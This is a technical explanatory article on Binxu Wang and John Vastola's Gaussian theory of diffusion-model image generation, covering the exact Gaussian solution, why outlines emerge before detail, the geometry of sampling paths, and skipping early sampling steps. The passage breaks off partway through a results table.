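# Binxu Wang and John Vastola's Gaussian theory of how diffusion models generate images

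## Early 2023: how diffusion models work, and what Wang and Vastola observed

A diffusion model generates images, sound or video by removing noise. During training, a neural network receives real images with random noise added and learns to estimate the clean images. To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from text prompts, works this way.

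In March 2023, *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (Wang and Vastola, 2023) addressed how a particular pattern of noise leads to a particular picture, and in what order the parts of the picture take shape. Binxu Wang was then finishing a doctorate in neuroscience. According to the Kempner Institute's page *Binxu Wang*, he became a research fellow that autumn at the institute, which is part of Harvard and studies natural and artificial intelligence. John Vastola worked in the neurobiology department of Harvard Medical School. Their answer, which they developed further in later papers, was that a formula containing only the mean and covariance of the training images describes much of the process.

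### Noise, score and denoiser

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small pictures, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, or one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Adding noise at level σ means adding to each number an independent random draw from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation σ:

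$$x = y + \sigma n$$

Here $y$ is the clean image, $x$ is the noisy image and $n$ is standard Gaussian noise. In *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) start sampling at σ = 80. The image values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so noise at that level hides almost all of the image. They then reduce σ to 0.

Some noisy images are more probable than others, and $p(x;\sigma)$ denotes their probability density at noise level σ. The score is the gradient of the log density, $\nabla_x \log p(x;\sigma)$. It is like an arrow at every point of image space, pointing towards more probable images. Nobody can write down the density of real photographs, so in practice people obtain the score through denoising instead of computing it from its definition.

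A denoiser $D(x,\sigma)$ takes a noisy image and its noise level and returns an estimate of the clean image. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average squared error, $\mathbb{E}\,\|D(y+\sigma n,\sigma)-y\|^2$. The estimate that minimizes this error is the average of all clean images that could have produced $x$, each weighted by its probability given $x$.

This average also yields the score. The density of noisy images is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one around each clean image. The gradient of the bump around $y$ is the bump itself multiplied by $(y-x)/\sigma^2$. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient divided by the thing itself, so one adds up these terms and divides by the total density. What comes out is the average of $(y-x)/\sigma^2$ over the clean images that $x$ might have come from, and the average of $y$ is just $D$. Therefore

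$$\nabla_x \log p(x;\sigma) = \frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

The score points from the noisy image toward the best guess of the clean one, so a network that denoises well also gives the score.

### From noise to picture

The probability flow ODE, an ordinary differential equation that Yang Song and colleagues introduced, uses the score to carry a noise pattern to a finished image. If σ itself serves as the clock, it reads

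$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = \frac{x - D(x,\sigma)}{\sigma}$$

Lowering the noise level σ by a small amount δ moves the image a fraction δ/σ of the way towards the denoiser's output. Going from σ = 80 to σ = 79, for instance, covers one eightieth of the distance. Karras and colleagues point out that a single step to zero noise would land exactly on that output, so Wang and Vastola read the output at each step as an *endpoint estimate*, the image the process is heading for. That single step would give a poor picture, because the estimate keeps changing as the noise decreases. Samplers therefore take many steps, each requiring at least one run of the network (one function evaluation).

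The equation has no randomness in it, so in principle the starting noise determines the finished image. Some other samplers add fresh noise along the way, but Wang and Vastola worked mainly with the deterministic version, where the question of how the noise determines the image has a definite answer.

Many models use a second convention, which shrinks the image as the noise grows so that the numbers stay in a steady range. A noisy image is then

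$$x = \alpha y + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\; n$$

with α falling from 1 at the clean end to nearly 0 at the noisy end. The usual name is "variance-preserving", since data with variance 1 keep variance 1 throughout. Dividing by α gives back the unrescaled form, with noise level $\sigma = \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}/\alpha$. At α = 0.6, say, σ is 4/3. The 2023 preprint uses the rescaled convention. Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, mostly leave the image alone and simply add noise. The two produce equivalent results, but a path drawn in one has a different shape from the same path drawn in the other.

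The mean μ of the training images is their average, taken number by number. The covariance Σ is a square table with a row and a column for every number in an image, and each entry gives how strongly two of those numbers vary together across the training set. The table is highly structured because neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. Its eigenvectors $u_k$ are the principal components. Each is an image-shaped pattern at right angles to all the others, and any training image can be rebuilt by adding the right amount of each pattern to μ. These amounts have no linear correlation with one another across the training set. The variance $\lambda_k$ is how much the amount of pattern $u_k$ varies from image to image. In natural photographs, broad patches of light and dark have large variances and fine textures have small ones. Both λ and σ² are variances in the same units, so one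 can compare the current noise level with any pattern's own variation.

### Why a perfect network would only retrieve

A network in training sees a finite number of images, $y_1$ to $y_N$. For a finite set one can write the ideal denoiser out in full, and Wang and Vastola do so in both papers:

$$D(x,\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x-y_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\|x-y_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}$$

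The output is a weighted average of training images. The weights come from a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The training image closest to $x$ gets the largest share, and that share grows as σ shrinks. For example, if there are only two training images, at squared distances 100 and 102 from $x$, their shares are 50.2% and 49.8% at σ = 10, and 73% and 27% at σ = 1. At σ = 0.1, the nearer image gets almost 100%.

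When the probability flow ODE uses this score, the endpoint estimate at high noise lies close to the mean of the training set, because no single image dominates. Karras and colleagues computed the ideal denoiser for CIFAR-10 and saw its output drift towards the dataset mean as they raised the noise. As σ falls, the weight concentrates on the training images nearest to $x$ and the path moves towards them, until one image holds all the weight and the path ends on it. Wang and Vastola describe this process as iterative image retrieval, in which the starting noise acts as a query and the result is always a training image.

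The formula is the exact minimum of the training objective for that finite set, assuming no augmentation such as adding mirror images. A network that reached this minimum could produce nothing new, apart from numerical error. Trained diffusion models do produce new pictures, so they must depart from the training-set score, and finding out how requires studying actual networks.

### Outline first, details later

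Wang and Vastola open the preprint by describing how a painter makes a landscape. The painter first places the border of land and sky, then adds mountains and trees, then rocks and small animals, and finally texture and shading. Wang and Vastola wanted to know whether a diffusion model builds a picture in a similar order.

Anyone watching the noisy image would probably think not. The picture seems to emerge whole, as if it had been under the noise from the start. *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* (Wang and Vastola, 2025), their plain-language account, describes a "veil of noise" that lifts only at the very end. The differences between nearby steps, which the preprint compares to successive layers of paint, give another impression. Early on they often look like a sketch of the final outline, and towards the end they become increasingly noisy.

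The endpoint estimate is more informative and shows a rough outline at the first step. For the prompt "a portrait of an aristocrat", Stable Diffusion's estimate began as a generic face-like shape. Blobs for the body and for hair or a hat soon appeared. Coarse facial features and colours followed, then facial hair, and the blob above the face turned into a hat. Fine detail in the face and clothes came last. Models without prompts, trained on handwritten digits, on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity portraits, behaved similarly.

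Ho, Jain and Abbeel had already reported this order in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). They tracked the same estimate on CIFAR-10 and wrote that "large scale image features appear first and details appear last." Wang and Vastola cite them for this observation.

Taken alone, the sequence of estimates is weaker evidence than it seems that layout settles before detail. The endpoint estimate approximates an average over possible clean images, and averages of many different images are blurry. Even the training-set denoiser, which can only retrieve, starts from a blur and sharpens. Another experiment by Ho and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing finished pictures. They froze the noisy image partway through sampling and completed it several times with fresh randomness. Completions from a late freeze differed only in fine detail, while those from an early freeze shared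 only large-scale features. So layout does settle before detail. Wang and Vastola use the variances λ to explain why layout survives heavy noise.

### The shape of the path

The preprint also describes the geometry of sampling. Each sampling step gives a point in image space, and together the points form a path from the starting noise $x_T$ to the finished image $x_0$. Wang and Vastola recorded such paths, with 51 time steps each, for five pretrained models. They measured how many dimensions each path occupies using the principal components of the points along that path, not those of the training images.

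| Model's training data | Numbers per image | Captured by two components | Captured by rotation | Components for 99.9% of the path | Components for 99.9% of the step-to-step changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 3,072 | 99.92% | 98.30% | 2 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 99.95% | 98.99% | 2 | 4 |
| LSUN-Church | 196,608 | 99.95% | 98.91% | 2 | 5 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 196,608 | 99.98% | 98.93% | 2 | 4 |
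| LAION-2B (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 16,384 | 99.54% | 97.51% | 5 | 34 |

Stable Diffusion uses fewer numbers to represent each image than the face model does because it works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end.

In a space of nearly 200,000 dimensions, then, the path for a face stays almost entirely in a flat plane. The plane through the starting noise and the finished image serves nearly as well as the best one, with 99.19% of the variance for Stable Diffusion and more for the others. Within it the path looks like a rotation from noise to image:

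$$x_t \approx \alpha_t\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2}\; x_T$$

This formula has no adjustable constants, since the sampling schedule fixes $\alpha_t$. But it needs the finished image $x_0$ as an input, so it cannot predict where a path will go.

The percentages can make the paths look simpler than they are. Any process that merely fades noise out while fading a picture in would stay in a plane, and those two ingredients make up most of the length of $x_t$. The gradual arrival of features contributes little. This effect is much weaker in the changes from one step to the next. Stable Diffusion's path as a whole is close to two-dimensional, but those changes need 34 components, out of only about fifty steps. Some of this complexity may come from guidance, a common technique that exaggerates the influence of the prompt. Wang and Vastola found that stronger guidance raised the dimensionality of both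 the path and its steps.

The rotation also depends on the scaling convention. Dividing the formula above by $\alpha_t$ gives $x_0$ plus a shrinking multiple of $x_T$, which traces a straight line. Wang and Vastola saw straighter, nearly one-dimensional paths with two of the samplers they tried on Stable Diffusion, LMSDiscrete and EulerDiscrete. They attributed this to the choice of solver, but a likely reason is that common implementations of those two samplers add noise without rescaling.

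Later measurements support the general picture. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Regularity in Deterministic Sampling of Diffusion-based Generative Models*, found that each path barely strays from the straight line between its ends, and that two directions besides that of the line are enough to describe the deviation. In these three dimensions, the paths have almost the same "boomerang" shape whatever the model, the prompt or the content of the image.

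Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, proved a version of the result for one kind of data, a mixture of round Gaussian clusters of equal width. If the centres of the clusters span $r$ dimensions, each path stays within $r+1$ dimensions. This is because the clusters are identical in every direction outside that span, so the part of the image that lies outside it can only shrink or grow as a whole. The bound is useful when $r$ is small. With one cluster for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, $r$ could be as large as 3,072, and the theorem would not rule out any path. Zheng and colleagues therefore also checked Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model than the one in the 2023 table, and found that a combination of the three preceding scores reproduces the score at each step to within 4–5%. This regularity holds over short stretches, so a path could still pass through many dimensions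 over its whole length.

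## March 2023: the exact solution for Gaussian data, and why outlines come first

Wang and Vastola solved the probability flow ODE exactly by assuming that clean images come from a single Gaussian distribution with the training set's mean μ and covariance Σ. Nobody can solve the ODE analytically for real photographs, which do not follow such a distribution. When Pierret and Galerne (2024) sampled from a Gaussian with CIFAR-10's covariance in *Diffusion models for Gaussian distributions*, the resulting pictures had no structure. But the assumption does preserve how pixels vary together across the training set.

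### Solving the equation

Adding Gaussian noise to Gaussian data gives another Gaussian, and the covariances add. At noise level σ the noisy images have mean μ and covariance Σ + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. Apart from a constant, their log density is $-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^T(\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(x-\mu)$. Its gradient is the score:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x;\sigma) = (\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(\mu - x)$$

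This score is linear in $x$ apart from the shift by μ. Pierret and Galerne also proved the converse, that if the score is linear at even one noise level, the data must be Gaussian. Photographs are not Gaussian, so for them the formula can only be an approximation.

The principal components remove the matrix inverse. Let $c_k = u_k\cdot(x-\mu)$ be the amount of pattern $u_k$ in the noisy image, measured from the mean. Along $u_k$, the matrix Σ + σ²I simply multiplies by $\lambda_k+\sigma^2$, so its inverse divides by the same number, and the score has the component $-c_k/(\lambda_k+\sigma^2)$. The denoiser is $x$ plus σ² times the score, so its output has the component

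$$c_k - \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_k+\sigma^2}\,c_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\sigma^2}\,c_k$$

The multiplier is the variance of the signal divided by the combined variance of signal and noise. Engineers call this rule the Wiener filter, the linear filter that recovers a signal from noise with the smallest average squared error. The filter returns the mean when σ² is far above $\lambda_k$, because almost everything along $u_k$ is then noise, and it leaves the noisy value nearly unchanged when σ² is far below $\lambda_k$.

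Putting this denoiser into the probability flow ODE gives a separate equation for each pattern:

$$\frac{dc_k}{d\sigma} = \frac{\sigma}{\lambda_k+\sigma^2}\,c_k$$

No other pattern appears in it. After division by $c_k$, the left side is the derivative of $\log c_k$ and the right side is the derivative of $\tfrac12\log(\lambda_k+\sigma^2)$. Integrating down from the starting noise level $\sigma_T$ gives

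$$c_k(\sigma) = c_k(\sigma_T)\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+\lambda_k}{\sigma_T^2+\lambda_k}}$$

The quantity $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\lambda_k}$ is the standard deviation of the noisy images along $u_k$, so each component stays the same number of standard deviations from the mean as σ falls. If the starting noise is 1.3 standard deviations from the mean along a pattern that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom, the finished image is too. Directions in which the training images do not vary have λ = 0, so the component along them shrinks to zero in proportion to σ.

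Setting σ = 0 gives the finished image directly from the starting noise:

$$x_0 = \mu + \sum_k \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_k}{\sigma_T^2+\lambda_k}}\;c_k(\sigma_T)\,u_k$$

Wang and Vastola compare this map to linear filtering because it turns noise into an image by multiplying each pattern by a fixed factor. That factor is the square root of the one a Wiener filter would use. A Wiener filter minimizes error by shrinking its estimates toward the mean, so its outputs vary less than real images do, and taking the square root restores the full variance. The starting noise contains roughly equal amounts of every pattern, but after the multiplication the high-variance patterns dominate the image.

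Part of this result was already known. In *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022), Khrulkov, Ryzhakov and colleagues proved that for Gaussian data and an infinitely long noising process, the map from image to noise is $\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$. Reversing it gives the map above in the limit of large $\sigma_T$. Wang and Vastola's solution adds the whole path between noise and image. Pierret and Galerne, who cite that solution, derived their own in matrix form and also solved the sampler that adds fresh noise at each step.

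Pierret and Galerne used their formulas to measure numerical error as the exact distance between the distribution a sampler produces and the one it should produce. For the CIFAR-10 Gaussian, starting the deterministic sampler from plain noise, whose covariance differs slightly from that of the correct starting distribution, gave an error of 0.07. Replacing the smooth path with 50 simple steps gave an error of 1.72, and with 1,000 steps 0.10. They then trained a network on a Gaussian texture, where the correct score is known. With Heun's method, a more accurate way of taking steps, the distance was 3.7 for the exact score and 56.7 for the network's, so the network's errors were much larger than the numerical ones even though the data were exactly Gaussian.

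### Why the path looks like a rotation

The solution also accounts for the flat, rotation-like paths that Wang and Vastola had measured. In the variance-preserving convention, with α close to 0 at the start, a component that begins at $z_k$ later has the size

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2\lambda_k + (1-\alpha^2)}\;z_k$$

The rotation formula would make it $(\alpha\sqrt{\lambda_k}+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2})\,z_k$. This formula adds $\alpha\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ and $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$, while the exact solution takes the square root of the sum of their squares. The two agree at the start and finish, and they agree throughout when $\lambda_k = 0$.

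In between, the discrepancy is always smaller than $z_k$ itself. Starting noise is spread evenly over all $D$ dimensions of image space. If the images vary in only $r$ of them, the squared error is therefore less than about $r/D$ of the noise's squared length. (Wang and Vastola print a bound about twelve times smaller, which already fails at λ = 1.)

Apart from the two ends of the path, the rotation formula contains only the noise schedule, not the mean or covariance. Wang and Vastola also derive a path of the same shape without assuming Gaussian data. If the denoiser's output stays fixed at any image $D$, the ODE gives $x=\alpha D+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$ times a constant. Any denoiser whose output changes slowly will produce something similar, so the close fit to a rotation in all five models is weak evidence about what those networks had learned.

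In the Gaussian model, working out the plane of the rotation from the first few steps and solving for $x_0$ gives roughly the average image, because the error along each pattern remains large until that pattern has nearly settled.

### Which features settle first

The order in which features settle depends on the covariance. Along a given pattern, the endpoint estimate is the current component multiplied by the Wiener factor. Dividing this by the component of the finished image gives the fraction of the final distance from the mean that the estimate has covered:

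$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\sigma^2}}$$

The starting noise cancels out, so a pattern follows the same timetable in every image. For three patterns with very different variances the fractions are:

| Noise level σ | λ = 100 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.71 |

Each pattern reaches 0.71 when σ² equals its variance. By σ = 1, the pattern with λ = 100 is almost finished, while the one with λ = 0.01 has barely begun. Wang and Vastola call the time around σ² = λ a feature's "critical period". This period is long, because a pattern goes from 0.10 to 0.995 over a hundredfold drop in noise. Patterns with similar variances therefore develop together, and the stages overlap heavily.

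In photographs, the patterns with the largest variances have low spatial frequency, which means they change slowly across the picture, like a bright sky above dark ground. A common approximation is that variance falls with the square of frequency, so doubling the frequency divides the variance λ by four and halves the noise level at which the pattern settles. Broad patches of light and colour therefore settle first, then medium-sized shapes, then texture.

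The same formulas explain why the noisy image looks different from the endpoint estimate. The estimate contains only patterns that occur in the training images, so it looks blurred rather than noisy. The noisy image has variance λ + σ² along each direction, so noise hides the thousands of fine patterns with tiny λ until the very end.

"Settled" here describes the endpoint estimate. In the deterministic sampler, the starting noise fixes every component of the finished image, coarse or fine. The estimate takes longer to settle only because it is an average over possible images.

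### What a nudge does

Changing the noisy image partway through and looking at the finished picture gives a better test of what is still open. Because the equations are linear, a nudge to one component grows or shrinks by the same factor as the component itself. In the variance-preserving convention, a nudge is multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_k}{1-\alpha^2+\lambda_k\alpha^2}}$$

on its way to the finished image. At the start this is $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, so a nudge of fixed size grows tenfold along a pattern with λ = 100 and shrinks to a tenth along one with λ = 0.01. At the end the factor is 1 for both. A nudge in a direction where the training images do not vary has no effect. Wang and Vastola use these factors to explain why early disturbances change layout and late ones change detail.

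The numbers depend on whether the image is rescaled. Without rescaling, the factor is $\sqrt{\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\sigma^2)}$, which never exceeds 1. At σ = 80 it is 0.12 for λ = 100 and 0.001 for λ = 0.01. The two sets of numbers are consistent because the rescaled image is about 80 times smaller at that noise level, so a nudge of one unit to it corresponds to a nudge of 80 units to the unrescaled image. In both conventions, an early nudge affects the high-variance pattern about a hundred times more than the low-variance one.

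Making the nudge a fixed fraction of the current noise avoids the problem. Its effect, relative to the pattern's own standard deviation, is then that fraction multiplied by $\sigma/\sqrt{\lambda_k+\sigma^2}$ in either convention. All patterns are easy to change at the start, and the high-variance ones become hard to change first. At σ = 80, the multiplier is close to 1 for all three patterns in the table. At σ = 1, it is 0.10 for λ = 100 but still 0.995 for λ = 0.01.

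The same multiplier gives the spread among finished images in Ho and colleagues' freezing experiment, so the Gaussian model reproduces their finding that completions of an image frozen late in generation differ only in detail.

### Changing the order by changing the noise

If this explanation is right, the order comes from the noise and the data, so a different kind of noise should change it. Standard noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, so it overwhelms the weak high frequencies long before the strong low ones. In *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research instead made the noise at each frequency proportional to the variance of the images at that frequency. In the Gaussian formula, this replaces σ² with σ²λ, so the λ cancels and every pattern has covered the same fraction, $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$.

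The networks they trained with this equalized noise did generate all frequencies at the same rate. They compared image quality using a version of the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. They tried two noise schedules for each kind of noise, and the table gives the better result.

| Images | Standard noise, 50 steps | Equalized noise, 50 steps | Standard noise, 1,000 steps | Equalized noise, 1,000 steps |
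|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.64 | 15.44 | 13.85 | 13.63 |
| CelebA (faces) | 10.10 | 9.45 | 6.59 | 8.56 |
| LSUN Church | 29.36 | 19.42 | 20.09 | 19.80 |

The two methods performed about equally well on CIFAR-10 and on churches with 1,000 steps, but standard noise was clearly better on faces with 1,000 steps, and equalized noise was much better on churches with 50. Falck and colleagues' description of the methods as "on par" is therefore fair for only some of the results. Equalized noise also gave more accurate fine detail. A simple classifier given only two numbers summarizing the highest frequencies could distinguish CIFAR-10 samples from real images with 62–65% accuracy when the samples were made with standard noise, but with only 52% accuracy, close to guessing, when they were made with equalized noise.

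So a diffusion model can make good pictures without working from coarse to fine, at least up to 128 × 128 pixels, the largest image size in the study. Falck and colleagues also tried models that work from fine to coarse. Those models failed in numerous experiments, although the researchers point out that this does not prove such a model is impossible to train.

A diffusion model generates outlines first because the noising process hides fine patterns first, so reversing it brings them back last. This limits the comparison with a painter, who chooses to begin with the outline.

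With standard noise, newer measurements agree with the theory. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) tracks how much of each frequency band the endpoint estimate has resolved and reports that low frequencies settle early and high ones only at the very end. Many current systems work on compressed representations instead of pixels, and the argument holds there only if variance also falls with frequency. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) shows that it does, for both images and video.

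### High variance first, or meaning first

Citing earlier work by Wang and Ponce, Wang and Vastola note that gender, head orientation, skin colour and background vary more across portraits than glasses, facial hair and hair texture do. They conclude that "semantic" features of a face also come early. The theory does not imply that, in general, what a picture shows is settled before how it looks. A Gaussian has a single peak and no categories, so a category such as "dog" is not one of its principal components.

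Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, measured when different kinds of information enter the image during generation. They compared a network that denoises an image unaided with one that also receives a fact about the image, such as its class label. The reduction in error at a given noise level measures how much the model is resolving that fact there. To avoid counting shared information twice, they added the facts one at a time and counted only what each added to those before it.

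In pixel images, the frequency bands came in order from low to high, as the theory predicts. They then used photographs from 485 ImageNet classes and supplied the class label, a mask marking the object's area, and the object's edges. In pixel space, the mask had a stronger effect than the class label and had it at higher noise, so the model was resolving the object's location before its class.

The order changed with the representation. Only RAE, which consists of features from the image-recognition model DINOv2, gave a clean sequence of class, mask and edges. In VAVAE, a compressed representation trained to align with a vision model, class came first, but mask and edges overlapped. The compressed representation from the Stable Diffusion line of work did not give a clean sequence either. These measurements depend on how well the networks were trained and on the order in which the facts are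 supplied. When Pan and colleagues supplied the mask before the class in RAE, class still came first.

The pixel result is roughly what we would expect from variance alone. An object's silhouette covers many pixels and changes them together, whereas telling two breeds of dog apart may depend on small details. Head orientation and skin colour also affect large areas of a portrait, which is enough to explain why they appear early, whatever they mean to a viewer. The RAE result may have a similar explanation, because DINOv2's features separate images by content. Differences between classes could therefore account for much of the variance in that representation, in which case the high-variance features that appear first would also be the meaningful ones. Measuring how much of the variance in each of the four representations lies between classes would test this.

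## Late 2023 to 2024: testing the formula on trained networks and skipping early steps

The exact solution describes a real diffusion model only to the extent that the network's score resembles the Gaussian one. *The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application* (Wang and Vastola, November 2023) argued that at high noise the two scores are nearly the same whatever the images look like, which is not obvious, since photographs are not Gaussian. Wang and Vastola tested this on trained networks and used it to shorten sampling. Their December 2024 journal paper added more tests and a longer discussion of why the formula works as well as it does.

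### Why only the mean and covariance matter at high noise

Wang and Vastola call the high-noise regime the "far field", a physics term for the region so far from a source of waves that the source's size and shape no longer matter. In their plain-language account of 2025, they compare it to aiming at the Earth from the edge of the galaxy, where the exact point one aims at makes no difference.

The argument starts from the training-set score, with all positions measured from the mean μ:

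$$\nabla_x \log p(x;\sigma) = \frac{\mu-x}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i w_i\,(y_i-\mu)$$

The first term points straight at the mean. The second depends on the weights, and the weight of training image $y_i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{(x-\mu)\cdot(y_i-\mu)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|y_i-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A typical training image lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}$ from the mean, where tr Σ is the sum of all the variances λ. The noise in $x$ points in a random direction, so the dot product has a size of about $\sigma\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}$. The first term in the exponent is then about $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}/\sigma$, and the second is about half the square of that. If σ is much larger than $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}$, both are small and the first dominates. The exponential of a small number $a$ is roughly $1+a$, so

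$$w_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\left[1+\frac{(x-\mu)\cdot(y_i-\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

Every training image gets nearly the same weight, with a little extra for those on the same side of the mean as $x$. When these weights go back into the score, the 1 contributes nothing, because deviations from the mean add up to zero. The other part averages the products of those deviations, and that average is the covariance:

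$$\nabla_x \log p(x;\sigma) \approx \frac{\mu-x}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\Sigma(\mu-x)}{\sigma^4}$$

Expanding the Gaussian score $(\Sigma+\sigma^2I)^{-1}(\mu-x)$ in powers of $\Sigma/\sigma^2$ gives the same two terms. The scores differ from the next order on, where the training-set score can contain terms quadratic in $x$ that depend on how skewed the image distribution is, while the Gaussian score remains linear.

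The condition on σ is hard to meet. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has a standard deviation of about 0.5, tr Σ is about 768 and its square root is about 28. For a 64 × 64 colour image, the square root is about 55. Sampling starts at σ = 80, so even the first step is not very deep in the far field. Wang and Vastola acknowledge that any data look Gaussian under enough noise. The "unreasonable effectiveness" in the title of their journal paper refers to how well the formula works at noise levels far below the range the argument covers.

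### Comparing the scores

Wang and Vastola tested three networks trained by Karras and colleagues. One generates CIFAR-10 images. The other two generate 64 × 64 images, one trained on 70,000 human portraits (FFHQ-64) and the other on 15,803 animal faces (AFHQv2-64). At each noise level, they drew random points and compared the network's score with the formula's. They divided the squared difference by the squared length of the network's score to get the fraction the formula left unexplained.

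Above σ ≈ 1.08, the Gaussian score explained more than 99% of the network's score on all three datasets. This range includes noise levels below $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$, the standard deviation of the strongest pattern, where the expansion in powers of $\Sigma/\sigma^2$ no longer converges. For CIFAR-10, Wang and Vastola also tried a Gaussian mixture with a separate mean and covariance for each of the ten object classes. Over the same range, the mixture explained less than a quarter of a percentage point more of the network's score than the single Gaussian did.

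The 99% figure is easier to reach than it sounds. At high noise, most of the score points from the noisy image back to the mean, so any formula that includes this pull explains most of the score. Wang and Vastola therefore compared the Gaussian score with an isotropic baseline, $(\mu-x)/\sigma^2$, which uses the average image but no covariance. The Gaussian score did better at every noise level. They plot the baseline's error without stating its value at σ = 1.08, but a simple case shows how well such a baseline can do. Suppose the data are exactly Gaussian, and ten of CIFAR-10's 3,072 patterns have variances far above σ² while the rest have almost none. The baseline is then completely wrong about those ten patterns, which determine the layout, and right about the others. It still passes the 99% mark, because it leaves only about 10/3,072 of the score, or 0.3%, unexplained.

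Wang and Vastola analyse this dilution using data in two well-separated round clusters. Between the clusters, the correct score at low noise points to the nearer one, while the Gaussian score points to the empty midpoint. The error is very large in one dimension, but with thousands of dimensions it affects only one direction, so the unexplained fraction becomes small. This also helps explain why the formula appears to work so far below σ = 28. Averaging over all directions compares the noise with the typical variation of a single pixel value, about 0.5, rather than with the total variation of the image.

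Wang and Vastola drew their test points from pure noise of standard deviation σ. These points closely resemble noisy photographs at σ = 80 but not at σ = 1, where a noisy photograph still has strong, broad patches of light and dark that pure noise lacks. The results at the lower end of the range therefore describe the area around a plain grey image better than the region a sampler passes through.

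### Comparing the paths

Comparing whole sampling paths avoids this second problem. It also shows whether small errors in the score accumulate from step to step, which a comparison at isolated points would not show. Wang and Vastola gave the network and the Gaussian formula the same starting noise. They ran the network with Heun's method and calculated the Gaussian path from the exact solution.

The mean squared difference between the paths stayed below 0.01 until σ ≈ 1.92 for CIFAR-10 and σ ≈ 4.37 for both sets of faces. This was about 9 of the 18 steps for CIFAR-10 and 17 of the 40 for the faces. A difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 0.1 per pixel value, which is small compared with the noise at that stage but is a fifth of the standard deviation of the images.

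The training-set score predicted the earliest part of the network's path slightly better than the Gaussian did. But its path diverged from the network's sooner than the Gaussian's did, below σ ≈ 15, and ended much further away.

Starting from the same noise, the Gaussian formula reproduced the colours, background, placement of objects and shading of faces in the network's finished pictures, but not their edges or textures. Wang and Vastola measured the resemblance by pixel differences and by LPIPS, a distance trained to imitate human judgements of image similarity. The Gaussian pictures were closer to the network's than the retrieved training images were in every comparison except one version of LPIPS on animal faces, where the difference was not significant. Pixel differences favour blurry pictures over sharp ones with details in the wrong place, so the LPIPS results are more convincing,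 although they showed a smaller advantage for the Gaussian pictures.

The formula also predicts that reversing the sign of the starting noise reverses the sign of every component, so the picture is reflected about the mean and light areas become dark. In their 2025 account, Wang and Vastola connect this to a finding by Jia and colleagues that reversing the noise can flip the attributes of a portrait, for instance from a white man to a black woman.

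### Analytical teleportation

If the formula predicts the early path, a sampler does not need the network there. Wang and Vastola call their shortcut analytical teleportation. It works as follows:

1. Compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training images, and from Σ the patterns $u_k$ and variances $\lambda_k$. This happens once per dataset.
2. Draw the starting noise $x_T$ at σ = 80, as usual.
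3. Choose a lower noise level $\sigma_{\text{skip}}$ and apply the exact solution: multiply the amount of each pattern in $x_T-\mu$ by $\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{skip}}^2+\lambda_k)/(80^2+\lambda_k)}$, and add μ back.
4. Give the result to the ordinary sampler and let it run the network from $\sigma_{\text{skip}}$ down to zero.

Step 3 needs only a few matrix multiplications. Heun's method runs the network twice per step, so each skipped step saves two network evaluations. The network needs no retraining. In 2021, Lee and colleagues had explored starting from a Gaussian fitted to the data, but they built it into the model's training.

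The table shows some of the results for 50,000 generated images per setting.

| Images | Function evaluations | Jump to σ | Saving | FID | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35 | none | – | 1.958 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 12.9 | 29% | 1.934 | −1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19 | 3.3 | 46% | 3.213 | +64% |
| AFHQv2-64 | 79 | none | – | 2.043 | – |
| AFHQv2-64 | 59 | 16.8 | 25% | 2.026 | −0.8% |
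| AFHQv2-64 | 47 | 5.4 | 41% | 3.206 | +57% |
| FFHQ-64 | 79 | none | – | 2.464 | – |
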